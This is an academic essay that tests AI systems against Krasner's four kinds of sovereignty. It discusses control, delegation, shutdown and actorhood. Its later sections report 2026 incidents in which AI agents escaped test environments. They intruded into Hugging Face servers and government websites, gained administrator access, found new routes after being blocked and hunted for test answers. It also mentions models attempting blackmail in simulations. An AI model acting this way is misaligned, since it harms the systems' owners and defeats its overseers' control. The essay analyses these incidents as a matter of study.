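# Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty as a test of whether an AI system is an international actor

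## What Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty are

Sovereignty sets states apart from every other organisation in international politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry defines the word's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. Politicians and scholars also use it for a government's control over its citizens, its control over its borders, its seat at the United Nations and its freedom from foreign interference. Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that these are four different things and that a state can have some of them while lacking others. His book *Sovereignty* (Krasner, 1999) makes this argument, and his article *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) restates it with a short definition of each kind. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, is among the scheme's critics,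 but writers on digital technology still use it.

Some of those writers now apply the word to software. An autonomous AI system is one that pursues goals over many steps without a person approving each step. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes some such systems that already hold cryptographic keys, manage digital assets and carry out transactions. A system would be an actor in international politics if it pursued its own aims and states had to take its conduct into account. Whether it would also be sovereign depends on which of the four meanings the speaker is using. It might plausibly have one or two kinds of sovereignty in fact, and none in law.

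### Authority and control

The four kinds of sovereignty differ in how they combine authority and control. Authority is a right to act or decide that others acknowledge. Where it works, people comply without being forced. Control is the ability to bring about or prevent an outcome, with or without a right to do so. A customs officer who opens a suitcase has authority and usually control, while a gang that decides which lorries get through a mountain pass has only control. Authority and control often go together, and Hu and Rong, summarising Krasner, note that a long loss of control can wear away a claim to authority.

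Authority can exist without a basis in law. Villagers who take their quarrels to an elder acknowledge the elder's right to judge, even if no statute grants it. The elder then has authority in fact (de facto) but not in law (de jure). This distinction matters for anything that starts without legal standing, such as a computer program, because people may defer to it even if a legislature refuses to give it any legal status.

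### The four kinds

Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what moves across a border: goods, money, people, data, ideas and, Krasner adds, disease. It concerns only control, and hardly anyone disputes that a state has the right to manage its borders. People who complain that globalisation has eroded sovereignty mean that the state can no longer do what it has the right to do. For example, a central bank is free to set any interest rate it likes, but if capital can leave the country overnight, the rate may not have the effect the bank wanted.

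Domestic sovereignty consists of an accepted authority structure within a polity and that structure's ability to regulate behaviour there. It was the main concern of the classic theorists Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who wrote amid religious wars. Both wanted a highly centralised authority that subjects of every confession would accept and have no right to revolt against. Krasner observes that this was never fully achieved and that heavy centralisation has not correlated with order, so the definition leaves the form of government open. For example, a government has both authority and control over taxation when people accept that parliament may tax them and the revenue office actually collects the money. If citizens regard the tax laws as rightful but evade them, the government has authority without control.

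International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an equal that can make treaties. The basic rule, in Krasner's wording, is that recognition goes to juridically independent territorial entities capable of entering into voluntary agreements. States are in this respect like individuals within a country, who are free and equal when they sign a contract, whatever their wealth. A small island state with no navy can sign a fisheries treaty with a great power as its formal equal. In practice, states bend the rule and tend to grant recognition when it serves their interests.

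Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from an entity's own decision-making structures. Outside pressure alone does not violate it. Every state is under pressure from others, so if pressure were enough, no state would have Westphalian sovereignty. Krasner's history of lending to governments illustrates the difference between pressure and authority. Renaissance bankers charged high interest to kings they distrusted, and kings sometimes defaulted, but the bankers gained no say in how the kings governed. Greece, however, could not service its foreign debt after a disastrous war with Turkey in 1897, and to get new loans it accepted a Control Commission with one member from each major power. This let foreign governments run part of the Greek state. The commission had absolute control over revenues it chose, including the customs of Piraeus and the state monopolies on salt,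 petroleum, matches and playing cards.

Interdependence sovereignty concerns control, international legal and Westphalian sovereignty concern authority, and domestic sovereignty concerns both. Krasner's 2001 definition of Westphalian sovereignty requires that outside authority be absent both in law and in fact. Communist Poland met only the first condition, since it was legally independent but for a time its minister of defence was a marshal in the Soviet army.

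### How the four come apart

These kinds of sovereignty are independent of one another, both in logic and in practice. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and the cases support this.

Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, so it had little interdependence sovereignty. Its Westphalian sovereignty could still remain intact, so long as no outsider tried to influence its domestic authority structures. Westphalian sovereignty can therefore reflect neglect by other states as easily as a state's own strength. Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997, lacked effective domestic sovereignty during the 1990s, in both authority and control, but other states continued to recognise it.

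The eastern European states of the Cold War also had recognition but lacked independence. The Soviet Union dictated the institutions and policies of Poland, Hungary, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Czechoslovakia after the Prague Spring, the 1968 reform movement that a Soviet-led invasion ended, is the instructive case for judging whether an entity is an actor. Krasner argues that its policies were not an autonomous state's responses to external constraints, because outsiders had imposed the structures and people that produced them. An observer who watched only the country's diplomacy would not have seen this difference.

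Members of the European Union deliberately gave up part of their Westphalian sovereignty. They used their international legal sovereignty, which lets them make treaties, to set up bodies with authority over them, such as the European Court of Justice.

All of these are recognised states that lacked another kind of sovereignty. By contrast, Somaliland, the breakaway north of Somalia, governed itself effectively in 2013 although no other state recognised it. An AI system also starts without recognition, so Somaliland is the only one of these cases it could resemble.

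| Kind | Authority or control | An entity that lacked it | What that entity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Control | Somalia, late 1990s | Westphalian sovereignty, while no outsider intervened |
| Domestic | Both | Zaire/Congo, 1990s | International legal sovereignty |
| International legal | Authority | Somaliland, as of 2013 | Domestic sovereignty |
| Westphalian | Authority | Soviet-dominated eastern Europe; in part, and by choice, EU members | International legal sovereignty |

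Some of the four meanings are linked. Krasner points out that a state that cannot keep illegal drugs from crossing its border will probably struggle to stop people using them at home. Losing interdependence sovereignty therefore tends to weaken the control part of domestic sovereignty.

### Organized hypocrisy, and two later revisions

Krasner calls the gap between the rules of sovereignty and the conduct of rulers "organized hypocrisy". The norms last for a very long time even though states keep breaking them. States break them partly because they endorse norms that contradict each other, such as non-intervention and universal human rights, so almost any policy violates one of them. The other reason is power. When a principle conflicts with a ruler's interests, the ruler usually follows the interests, because no authority above states can prevent it. Professing a norm is also easy. Krasner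 records that by September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 existing United Nations human rights instruments, and the United States had ratified six. He found that leaders have usually honoured the rule about recognition but have treated the rule against outside authority as much more provisional. Most states today fall short on at least one of the four kinds of sovereignty, so having all four in full is a poor test for an AI system.

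In his 2001 article, Krasner changed the label "Westphalian sovereignty" to "Vattelian sovereignty" because the older name rests on a historical mistake. Textbooks commonly date the system of independent states from the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, but Krasner argues that the peace had almost nothing to do with non-intervention. Its treaties limited German princes' control over religion in their own lands by giving Catholics in Lutheran states and Lutherans in Catholic ones the right to worship at home. Sweden received its new German territories as fiefs of the Holy Roman Empire, which was a medieval arrangement. The principle that rulers should stay out of one another's domestic affairs came from two jurists of the later eighteenth century, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff. Latin American states championed it in the nineteenth century, and the United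 States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. The idea stayed the same under the new label, and later writers, including Hu and Rong, have mostly kept the older word. By 2013 Krasner was writing the two names side by side.

By 2013 Krasner had also shortened the list to three kinds. He defined domestic sovereignty as the ability to regulate activities both within and across a state's borders, which absorbs interdependence sovereignty. This loses little for states, as the drugs example suggests, but it could lose a lot for software. A program might control what data and money enter and leave the machines it runs on while governing nobody, and the three-part version has no separate category for that. The 2013 definition of domestic sovereignty also covers only effective regulation, not whether the governed accept it, so the four-part version is better for distinguishing obedience from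 mere compulsion.

### Two uses of "AI sovereignty"

Most people who write about AI sovereignty mean something that a state has or wants. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern strategically important AI systems according to national law and the public interest, with enough independence over data, computing power, model adaptation and safety controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this goal a cornerstone of digital policy whose meaning remains fluid. It is doubtful how far any state could reach it, because AI depends on research collaborations, supply chains and stores of data that no country can separate from entirely (Brookings, 2026). In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) add that states pursue sovereignty through AI as well as over it, by using the technology, much of which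 is privately controlled, to perform the functions of government.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) sorts national AI policies under Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty. Interdependence sovereignty covers rules about data leaving the country, such as South Korea's investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending user data abroad. Domestic sovereignty covers economic security and authority over data and infrastructure, including the claims that Indigenous nations in Canada have made since 1998 to own and control their own data. Westphalian sovereignty covers efforts to keep foreign models from dominating a nation's language and culture. South Korea's national models were partly a response to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 that described the ownership of Dokdo, a territory South Korea regards as its own, as disputed with Japan. International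 legal sovereignty covers alliances, such as Singapore and Rwanda's collaboration on an AI handbook for small states.

Some examples fit Krasner's headings better than others. Data rules are a clear case of border control. But a foreign chatbot that gives an unwelcome answer about Dokdo holds no authority in the South Korean government, so by Krasner's definition it does not violate Westphalian sovereignty. Small states that pool their expertise are also a poor fit, because they are using recognition they already had. The loose fit matters less because Yew and colleagues are tracing how the word "sovereignty" is used by governments and the companies that now sell them "sovereign" clouds and language models, not measuring who holds sovereignty. In all their examples, a state or a people holds sovereignty and wants to control AI.

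In the other use of the phrase, the AI system itself holds the sovereignty. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a 2026 newsletter essay, concerns an incident in which AI agents broke out of OpenAI's internal testing environment and got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. The essay calls the agents rogue but "not truly sovereign", because their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut them down. Hu and Rong use a similar test in defining "agentic sovereignty" as the capacity of an AI agent to persist, act and control resources without any single party being able to override it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) instead treat certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, on the grounds that such systems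 are already centres of power in practice. Power in that broad sense does not correspond to any particular one of Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty.

No published work appears to go through the four kinds of sovereignty one by one and establish which of them an AI system holds. Hu and Rong come closest. They describe all four, along with the distinction between authority and control, as background, but then assess AI agents by a single notion of their own, which they say involves no claim to rightful rule. In Krasner's terms, that notion is mostly about control, and only over the agent's own continued operation. An agent that nobody could switch off might still govern no one and have no standing with any state, and a single scale from less to more sovereign cannot show this.

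## Deciding what is tested and what a result can show

Testing an AI system against the four kinds of sovereignty takes four steps. The tester names the entity, decides what will stand in for territory, works out whose control each finding describes, and records what is true in practice separately from what is true in law. Either of the first two decisions can reverse an answer, so the tester should make both before looking at any evidence.

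### Naming the entity

When a French minister signs a treaty, the act belongs to France, but AI systems have no such settled unit to which an act belongs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a group of cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say where the agent that approved the connection came from. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, and the other models as partners or tools.

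The main candidates for a sovereignty test are the developer, the model and a running system of agents. The developer is the simplest, since a company has staff, a bank account and legal personality. But testing the developer only describes a company. That is relevant to concerns about corporate power, but it doesn't show whether the AI system is an international actor.

When people say that "an AI" did something, they often mean the model, but the model is a poor candidate for sovereignty. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the entities associated with a language model might have a mind, and they give three objections to choosing the model, all from the philosopher David Chalmers. The first is that a model is an abstract function, fixed by its architecture and weights, and need not be running anywhere. The second is that it does not change during a conversation.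 The third is that it behaves so differently across settings that no coherent description fits it. The first objection alone rules the model out for sovereignty, because an abstract function cannot hold a cryptographic key or close a network port.

That leaves the running system, which is one or more models working with their instructions, memory, tools, credentials and machines. Only a running system operates anything. Its boundaries are hard to draw. They don't follow the hardware, since successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin defend the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. They also take seriously two views based on personas, the recurring characters a model adopts. Chalmers prefers the thread, which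 continues even if a different model takes over the conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) records six framings of an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system with its surrounding scaffold.

These proposals are about minds and selves. A sovereignty test does not require a mind, but it does require something that lasts long enough to hold a domain and remains the same thing while holding it. Arbel and colleagues offer a more useful standard, which separates "thin" identity, which ties an AI's act to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out units with stable and coherent goals. They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content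 as long as either of them gets what she wants, they will willingly trade blame and money, and the law has to treat them as one. By the same reasoning, a swarm of AI agents is one entity for as long as its members work for the same goals, and a copy that starts to pursue something else is no longer part of it.

Findings about shutdown depend heavily on what counts as the agent. Closing a conversation destroys the agent if the agent is that single conversation, but barely affects it if the agent is all the instances of a model with shared goals, because the rest carry on. Two testers who asked whether outsiders can switch the AI off could therefore watch the same event and give opposite answers.

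The tester has to apply all four meanings of sovereignty to the same entity. Otherwise, the tester could credit "the AI" with the developer's invitation to a summit, the model's users in a hundred countries and one agent's control of a server, even though no single entity has all three. The entity need not be tightly unified, however. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that diplomats treat a government as one actor even though its decisions come out of coalitions and bureaucracies.

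### Land or a functional domain

Krasner's sovereign state is territorial, which he describes as having political authority over a defined geographic space, whereas authority in tribal orders extends over people. No AI system governs any land. The tester can still require land, or can instead accept a functional domain, meaning the servers, accounts and networks that the system controls.

The best reason for requiring land is that it keeps states and AI systems comparable. If a state's border is a line on the ground and an AI's "border" is a list of permitted internet addresses, then a finding that both have interdependence sovereignty may rest on two different meanings of the word. Land is also scarce. Two governments that claim the same valley have to settle which of them rules it, whereas anyone who wants another account or server can get one. And every server is in a country whose police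 can unplug it. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab (2024) keep the land requirement in *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and Failed States*. They suppose an AI with de facto control over a territory, as the Taliban had in Afghanistan, but give no example and do not explain how it would come about. With land required, every existing AI system scores nothing on border control or domestic rule. That result is clear, but the test would not distinguish a chess program from a system that ran half the world's payments.

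Krasner's own list of exceptions can support the case for a functional domain. In an exclusive economic zone at sea, the coastal state controls commercial activities such as seabed mining but not shipping, so its authority depends on the activity as well as the location. In Andorra, France and Spain appoint members of the highest court. The Order of Malta has diplomatic representation but no territory. Philpott thinks that oddities like Andorra and the Order of Malta do little to weaken the territorial model, and for states he is probably right. But they show that the vocabulary of sovereignty can remain useful when authority is separated from land. Srivastava and Bullock add that some international relations scholars already write of the "virtual sovereignty" of online platforms.

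Online accounts, for example, are a domain with real boundary disputes but no land. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study who should decide whether a user may send an AI agent into her own account to search, book or buy. The platform wants to protect its systems and can shut automated visitors out, while the user already has permission to do all these things by hand. Both have a plausible claim to decide what may enter. The example also shows a weakness of functional domains, which tend to sit inside one another. A user's account exists within a platform, the platform may run in another company's data centre, and the data centre is subject to a state.

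For an AI system, the functional domain is the better choice because it lets the test tell one system from another. The tester should be able to list the machines, accounts and networks that make up the domain, and to show that things cross its edge and that the system can stop some of them. The record should say that the answer is a functional one and give the answer for land beside it. The tester can then record the police's power to unplug the server as a finding about outside authority, rather than abandon the test. Recognition is an exception because Krasner's rule gives it to territorial entities, so land remains part of that question unless states change the rule.

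### Whose control it is

Much of the control an AI system exercises may belong to someone else. The tester therefore applies an attribution rule to every finding, based on who operates the control, who sets its terms, and who can revoke it. Suppose an AI agent blocks suspicious logins to a hospital's records. The agent operates the control, but the hospital's security office wrote the policy and can withdraw the agent's credentials at any time. The control is therefore delegated, and the tester records it in the hospital's profile.

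Zhang and Xu spell out what makes such an arrangement a delegation. The account holder can end it, the agent acts as her representative and does not become the new owner, the agent can do nothing that she could not do herself, and the arrangement changes only how she uses her rights. If nobody can revoke the automation, they hold, the claim to delegation fails, and the arrangement looks more like a gift.

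Revocation is central to several proposed designs. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), ownership binds an agent to a responsible human. Delegation lasts for a fixed period, and the owner can end it early if the agent misbehaves. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent keeps its access only while it appears trustworthy. A sudden fall in its reputation score would cancel its permissions and those of every agent further down the delegation chain. A tester should treat these features as plans. A case in which someone revoked control and the system stopped would be good evidence that control can be revoked.

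The terms are harder to attribute than the operation. According to Arbel and colleagues, an agent's goals come from its training data, two sorts of reward training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent encounters while working, and no human controls or even observes all of these. People also use less control than they have. Users can review each step and stop the agent at any point, but most software engineers let it finish and look only at the result. In the hospital example, an accurate entry would record both that the security office set the policy and that the agent worked out for itself what counts as suspicious.

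The attribution rule is especially useful when a paper calls agents "sovereign". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) uses the word for agents that run inside sealed hardware and generate their own cryptographic keys there, so that nobody, including the person who deployed them, can extract the keys or sign in the agent's place. But the paper also says that a principal holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the profit. Under the attribution rule, most of the agent's control is therefore delegated, however well the hardware protects it.

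Control is the AI's own only if nobody can revoke it and the system can change the terms on which it acts. If the principal dies and the owner keys are lost, the first condition is met. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, also meets it, because its author can't recall it after publishing it, but no one thinks a smart contract governs itself. If the agent can't change its terms, it is still carrying out a dead person's instructions, and the record should describe it that way.

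An AI system seizes control when it takes control without permission from whoever was entitled to grant it. Seizures also have to be attributed to an actor. If a criminal sends agents to take over a company's network, the agents have seized control from the company, but they hold it by delegation from the criminal, so it belongs in the criminal's profile. A seizure is the AI's own only if no person directed it. The agents that got into Hugging Face's networks in 2026 may be an example, because no human knew about or approved the intrusion, even though OpenAI could still have shut them down.

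### Recording the answers

For each kind of sovereignty, the tester records what holds in fact, what holds in law, and whether any control is the AI's own, delegated or seized. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) draws a similar distinction between law and fact, but its purpose is to help operators control the AI infrastructure they depend on. It defines legal sovereignty as formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access rights, and operational sovereignty as the ability to observe, decide and act. An operator that owns a data centre outright but relies on an outside provider to monitor it has legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty. An AI system is likely to be in the opposite position, able to observe, decide and act but without formal control.

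The columns need different evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the organisation deploying an agent can list every file, network destination and credential the agent may use. It adds that the agent can stay within this list and still exceed the legal authority its principal granted. An agent with access to the company's email and bank account has the technical means to agree to a ten-year lease, whether or not anyone authorised it to. Access logs therefore help to fill in the first column, while contracts and statutes help to fill in the second. Authority that people acknowledge without any legal basis also belongs in the first column.

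The table shows a possible record for an imaginary purchasing agent that a manufacturer puts in charge of its supplier accounts. The domain is functional.

| Kind | In fact | In law | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Screens incoming offers and outgoing payments | Nothing; the manufacturer holds the accounts | Delegated |
| Domestic | Gives tasks to subordinate agents, which carry them out | Nothing | Delegated |
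| International legal | Nothing | Nothing | None to attribute |
| Westphalian | Nothing; the manufacturer can rewrite its instructions | Nothing | None to attribute |

The last column attributes two kinds of sovereignty to the manufacturer. Anyone who read only the "in fact" column would credit the agent with some of both. Real records will also have gaps, because companies seldom publish their access logs, and a gap is entered as "unknown" rather than "nothing".

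### What a result can show

A record with real entries would not show that the system was an actor in international politics, even if some of the control was the AI's own, and an empty record would not show that it wasn't.

Sovereignty is not necessary for being an actor. Srivastava and Bullock note that scholars of global governance already attribute agency to corporations, non-governmental organisations and international organisations. The largest technology companies are richer than most states, and governments take them into account when planning. Yet none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty, because states exclude them from what one scholar calls a "sovereignty cartel". Mahmoudi and Moradinasab give the example of armed groups, citing a 2002 Security Council resolution that referred to the responsibility of rebel groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which were not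 recognised as states. Rebels are a less clear example than companies, because they often hold land and rule the people on it, and so may have domestic sovereignty in fact. If the tester has accepted functional domains, even a small charity has a little border control, since it decides who can read its files, but that control does not explain the charity's influence on governments.

Control is not sufficient either. A firewall inspects the traffic that reaches a network and lets some of it through. It may do this more thoroughly than any customs service, but it has no aims. Making it larger or faster, or giving it a whole country's traffic, would increase its control without giving it aims. The same is true of a system that learns its filtering rules from data, as long as it applies them for whoever installed it.

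The deeper difficulty is that Krasner's categories presuppose an actor who holds sovereignty, so applying them to an AI system does not establish that the system is an actor. Krasner starts from rulers who want to stay in power, and his four kinds of sovereignty sort the things that such rulers have, lose, and trade for one another. He points out that two of the main theories of international relations, neorealism and neoliberal institutionalism, also start by assuming that states are unified and rational.

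The attribution rule can provide a little more evidence of a system's aims than the categories can. To find that control is the AI's own, the tester has to find that the system can change the terms of that control and that no one else can take it away. If the system kept changing the terms in one direction, even when people tried to stop it, that would be evidence of aims. The evidence would come from the struggle over control, so a tester who merely noted that the system controlled a network would not have it.

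If an AI system has only delegated control, that control is no evidence that the system has aims of its own, though it could still have them. Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents with employees, and take the extreme case of a Wal-Mart worker who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart gave the worker the job and access to the shop, but the plan to kill was the worker's own.

### Whether norms make the players

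Philpott would object that sovereignty does not only describe what existing players hold, because its norms also make the players. He considers Krasner's failure to deal with this the most important shortcoming of Krasner's book. Philpott compares these constitutive norms to the rules of chess, which define the board, the number of players and the moves each may make. Without the rules there would be no game to play badly or cheat at. The norms of the modern international system define sovereign states as its legitimate polities and exclude baronies, tribes, churches and empires. *The utopia and reality of sovereignty* (2008) also uses a theory of rules, derived from the philosopher John Searle, to examine Krasner's argument.

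Krasner anticipated the chess comparison and rejected it. A player who moves a bishop in a straight line ruins the game, he argued, whereas states constantly break the rules of sovereignty and international politics carries on. Philpott answers that a casual basketball game is a better comparison. The players foul all the time, but there can be fouls only because there are rules. Likewise, an invasion violates sovereignty only if there is a state with a claim to be left alone.

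This reply counters Krasner's argument from rule-breaking, but he had another. In *Recognition Organized Hypocrisy Once Again*, Krasner (2013) argues that leaders treat principles of authority in international politics as instruments, calculating which of several conflicting principles will serve them. After decolonisation, for example, governments readily recognised new states that could barely govern, because they needed someone there to make agreements with. On this account, norms matter because they give states convenient points on which to coordinate. Krasner and Philpott disagree about whether leaders could think outside the norms if they wished. Krasner believes they routinely do, while Philpott believes that even their departures from the norms make sense only within the scheme.

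An AI system's prospects depend on whether Krasner or Philpott is right. If Krasner is right, a government could begin to deal with an AI as a counterpart as soon as doing so served its interests, and breaking the norms would be one drawback among others. On Philpott's view, an AI could not become an international actor however much it controlled, because the present norms recognize states, not AI systems. But the norms can change. Philpott's examples include the founding of what became the European Union and the United Nations' rejection of colonialism, after which colonies across Africa and Asia became states. A similar change might make an AI an international actor even if it had gained no new abilities.

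Philpott also refuses to count interdependence sovereignty as sovereignty, because it involves "mere power, not constitutional authority". For states this is a dispute about terminology, since a state that loses control of its borders usually keeps other kinds of sovereignty. But it could decide the result for an AI, because control over flows is the kind of sovereignty that software can most easily have. A system that filtered its networks perfectly but had no other kind of sovereignty would have none by Philpott's standard.

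Constitutive rules can confer a status, but it is less clear that they can supply aims. The rules of chess make a piece of wood a bishop without giving it any aims. If states admitted an AI to treaty talks, they would have to take its conduct into account, which is half of what makes an actor, but admitting it would not settle whether it pursued aims of its own.

Companies complicate the comparison with chess, because their aims do depend on rules. A company can seek a merger only because company law and its own articles turn the wishes of many people into one decision. Arbel and colleagues hope for a similar effect with AI. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run, and that could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AIs need money and computing power whatever their goals, so those in charge would have reason to share control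 only with AIs that shared their goals. Corporations that chose badly would lose their resources and fail, and each survivor would end up with a coherent set of goals. If this forecast came true, a legal rule would have helped to make an actor, much as Philpott's view suggests. But the rule would work by organising goals that the AIs already had, so it would not make an actor of a system that had none.

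### Actor or tool

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that AI systems are already actors in practice. They make what they call a functional claim, about AI's role in society, and leave consciousness and personhood aside. On their criterion, an entity is an actor when others must orient their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. For example, a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it, and millions of drivers change their route because a navigation program redirects them. People came to treat corporations as actors for similar practical reasons, without believing that corporations have souls. The criterion excludes markets, media and cultures, which shape behaviour but have no clear boundaries and produce no outputs traceable to a single source.

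But a national firewall seems to meet this criterion. Writers choose their words with the firewall in mind, readers experience a blocked page as a decision, and few of them can get around it. It also has clear boundaries and discrete outputs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list further qualities, such as drawing on information from vast populations and being opaque even to designers. These would exclude a simple filter but not the bank's fraud-detection system, which does what the bank installed it to do. The criterion is good for identifying systems with power over people, but it cannot distinguish a system that has aims from a very effective instrument of someone else's aims.

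A 2026 article from St Petersburg, *The Phenomenon of Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Modern International Processes*, goes further and applies the concept of actorhood directly to international relations. It finds that AI is becoming "a full-fledged participant" in the international system and gradually acquiring subjectivity. It points to the use of AI in diplomacy, its influence on the nature of war and its role in new instruments of geopolitical influence. But these are things that states do with AI, and they fit the view that AI is a tool at least as well as the view that it is an actor.

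The legal scholar Jack Balkin stated the tool view in 2015, in a passage that Arbel and colleagues quote and oppose. He wrote that because the law does not treat AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities, the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines do good or harm. Another legal scholar, Ryan Calo, thought little was gained by pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab call AI a new actor and expect it to do more damage to states than rebel groups have done, but even they concede that a state, a company or a person is always behind it.

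Arbel and colleagues reply with the example of a user who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading. The agent has to choose the venue, decide whom to invite and resolve clashing dates. No human makes these decisions, and calling the agent a tool does not help anyone predict them. In more troubling cases, frontier models in simulations have attempted blackmail, which nobody had trained or told them to do. The argument depends only on what best explains and predicts behaviour, not on whether the agent is conscious. It convincingly answers Balkin and Calo, whose remarks concerned much less capable machines. It also holds when the agent works for a human, since employees make decisions even though they have employers.

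The poetry reading gives a foreign ministry no reason to care. Arbel and colleagues describe systems with goals that no human fully chose, while Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe systems that other people cannot ignore. An international actor has to fit both descriptions. They may not fit the same entity, because the goals belong to a running system that might last an afternoon, while much of the influence belongs to a model or product that a company maintains for years.

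## Does the AI control what crosses borders?

Interdependence sovereignty is the kind an AI system could most easily hold in practice, because it requires only the ability to let some things across a border and keep others out, not a recognised right to do so.

For an AI system, the border is usually the edge of a functional domain, such as the connection between a company's network and the internet, or the point where a payment leaves a country's banks. Software already operates at many such points. The tester has to find out what arrives at the border, what the system lets through, what it blocks, and whether what it blocks stays out.

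### Crossing, weakening and controlling

If hundreds of smugglers drive vans of cigarettes past a customs post and the officers catch only a few, the state has lost some control of its border. But none of the smugglers decides what else may cross. A gang that forced the officers out and chose which vans could pass would control what crosses.

A state can lose control over what crosses its border without anyone else gaining that control, including whoever got across. Krasner reports the complaint that governments cannot control knowledge because of the internet and cannot guarantee public health because people travel so fast. An influenza virus that arrives with a traveller, for example, weakens the state's control over its border but does not take over that control.

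Different evidence is needed to show that an AI system crossed a border, weakened control over it, or controls it. A single log entry can establish a crossing. Weakening appears over time, for example when guards catch a smaller share of attempts, or when intruders return by a new route after the guards close the old one. The best evidence of control is that the system refused entry to something that would otherwise have got in, and the people who wanted it in could not reverse the decision.

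### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly entered outside systems without authorisation. The best documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models were taking a cybersecurity test under reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release. While looking for answers to the test, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented".

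On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines breached an Australian government website for healthcare statistics and reached data that were not yet public. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, describes this as probably the first time an AI agent had autonomously hacked a government system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September, saying that the agent had "infiltrated" the site, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites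 without authorization*, report that the breaches also affected the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. The agents did not reach anyone's medical records.

Other OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents, as Tsvetelina van Benthem records in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. It had still not named them by late September, Smalley and Greig report. On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude.

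All of these were crossings, but two lesser incidents from the same summer were not. OpenAI's agents tried to breach the website of the US Department of Education and failed. They also copied data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, without OpenAI's permission. Those data were public, so the agents did not get past any barrier the regulator had set. "Unauthorised" can mean without the developer's permission or without the site owner's, but only the owner's permission marks a border that the owner is trying to control.

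There is also some evidence that control over cross-border traffic weakened. OpenAI closed off one route in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. The company's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. The Australian government learned of the June breach almost three months late, and it could not regulate traffic it did not know about. OpenAI had discovered the breach in mid-August and told the Medicare agency on 10 September. Albanese complained that OpenAI's only notification was an email to a generic government inbox. He also said that there were no broader compromises of the country's network, so the damage to Australia's control was limited.

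There is much less evidence that the agents controlled what crossed borders. The strongest evidence comes from the days when they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and, later, to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An administrator can usually change what enters a system and lock other users out, so the agents may briefly have been able to control traffic there. They used their access to look for answers and to gain more access, and OpenAI then stopped the test runs and quarantined the model's weights. The agents had possible control for a few days, but there is no known case in which they decided what could enter or leave.

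The German website is another borderline case. If the agents could keep the owner's pages off the site, they decided for a time what appeared on it. But letting other agents post on a bulletin board is closer to allowing access than to controlling it. To count this as control, a tester would need to know whether the agents had refused any messages and whether the owner had tried and failed to take the site back.

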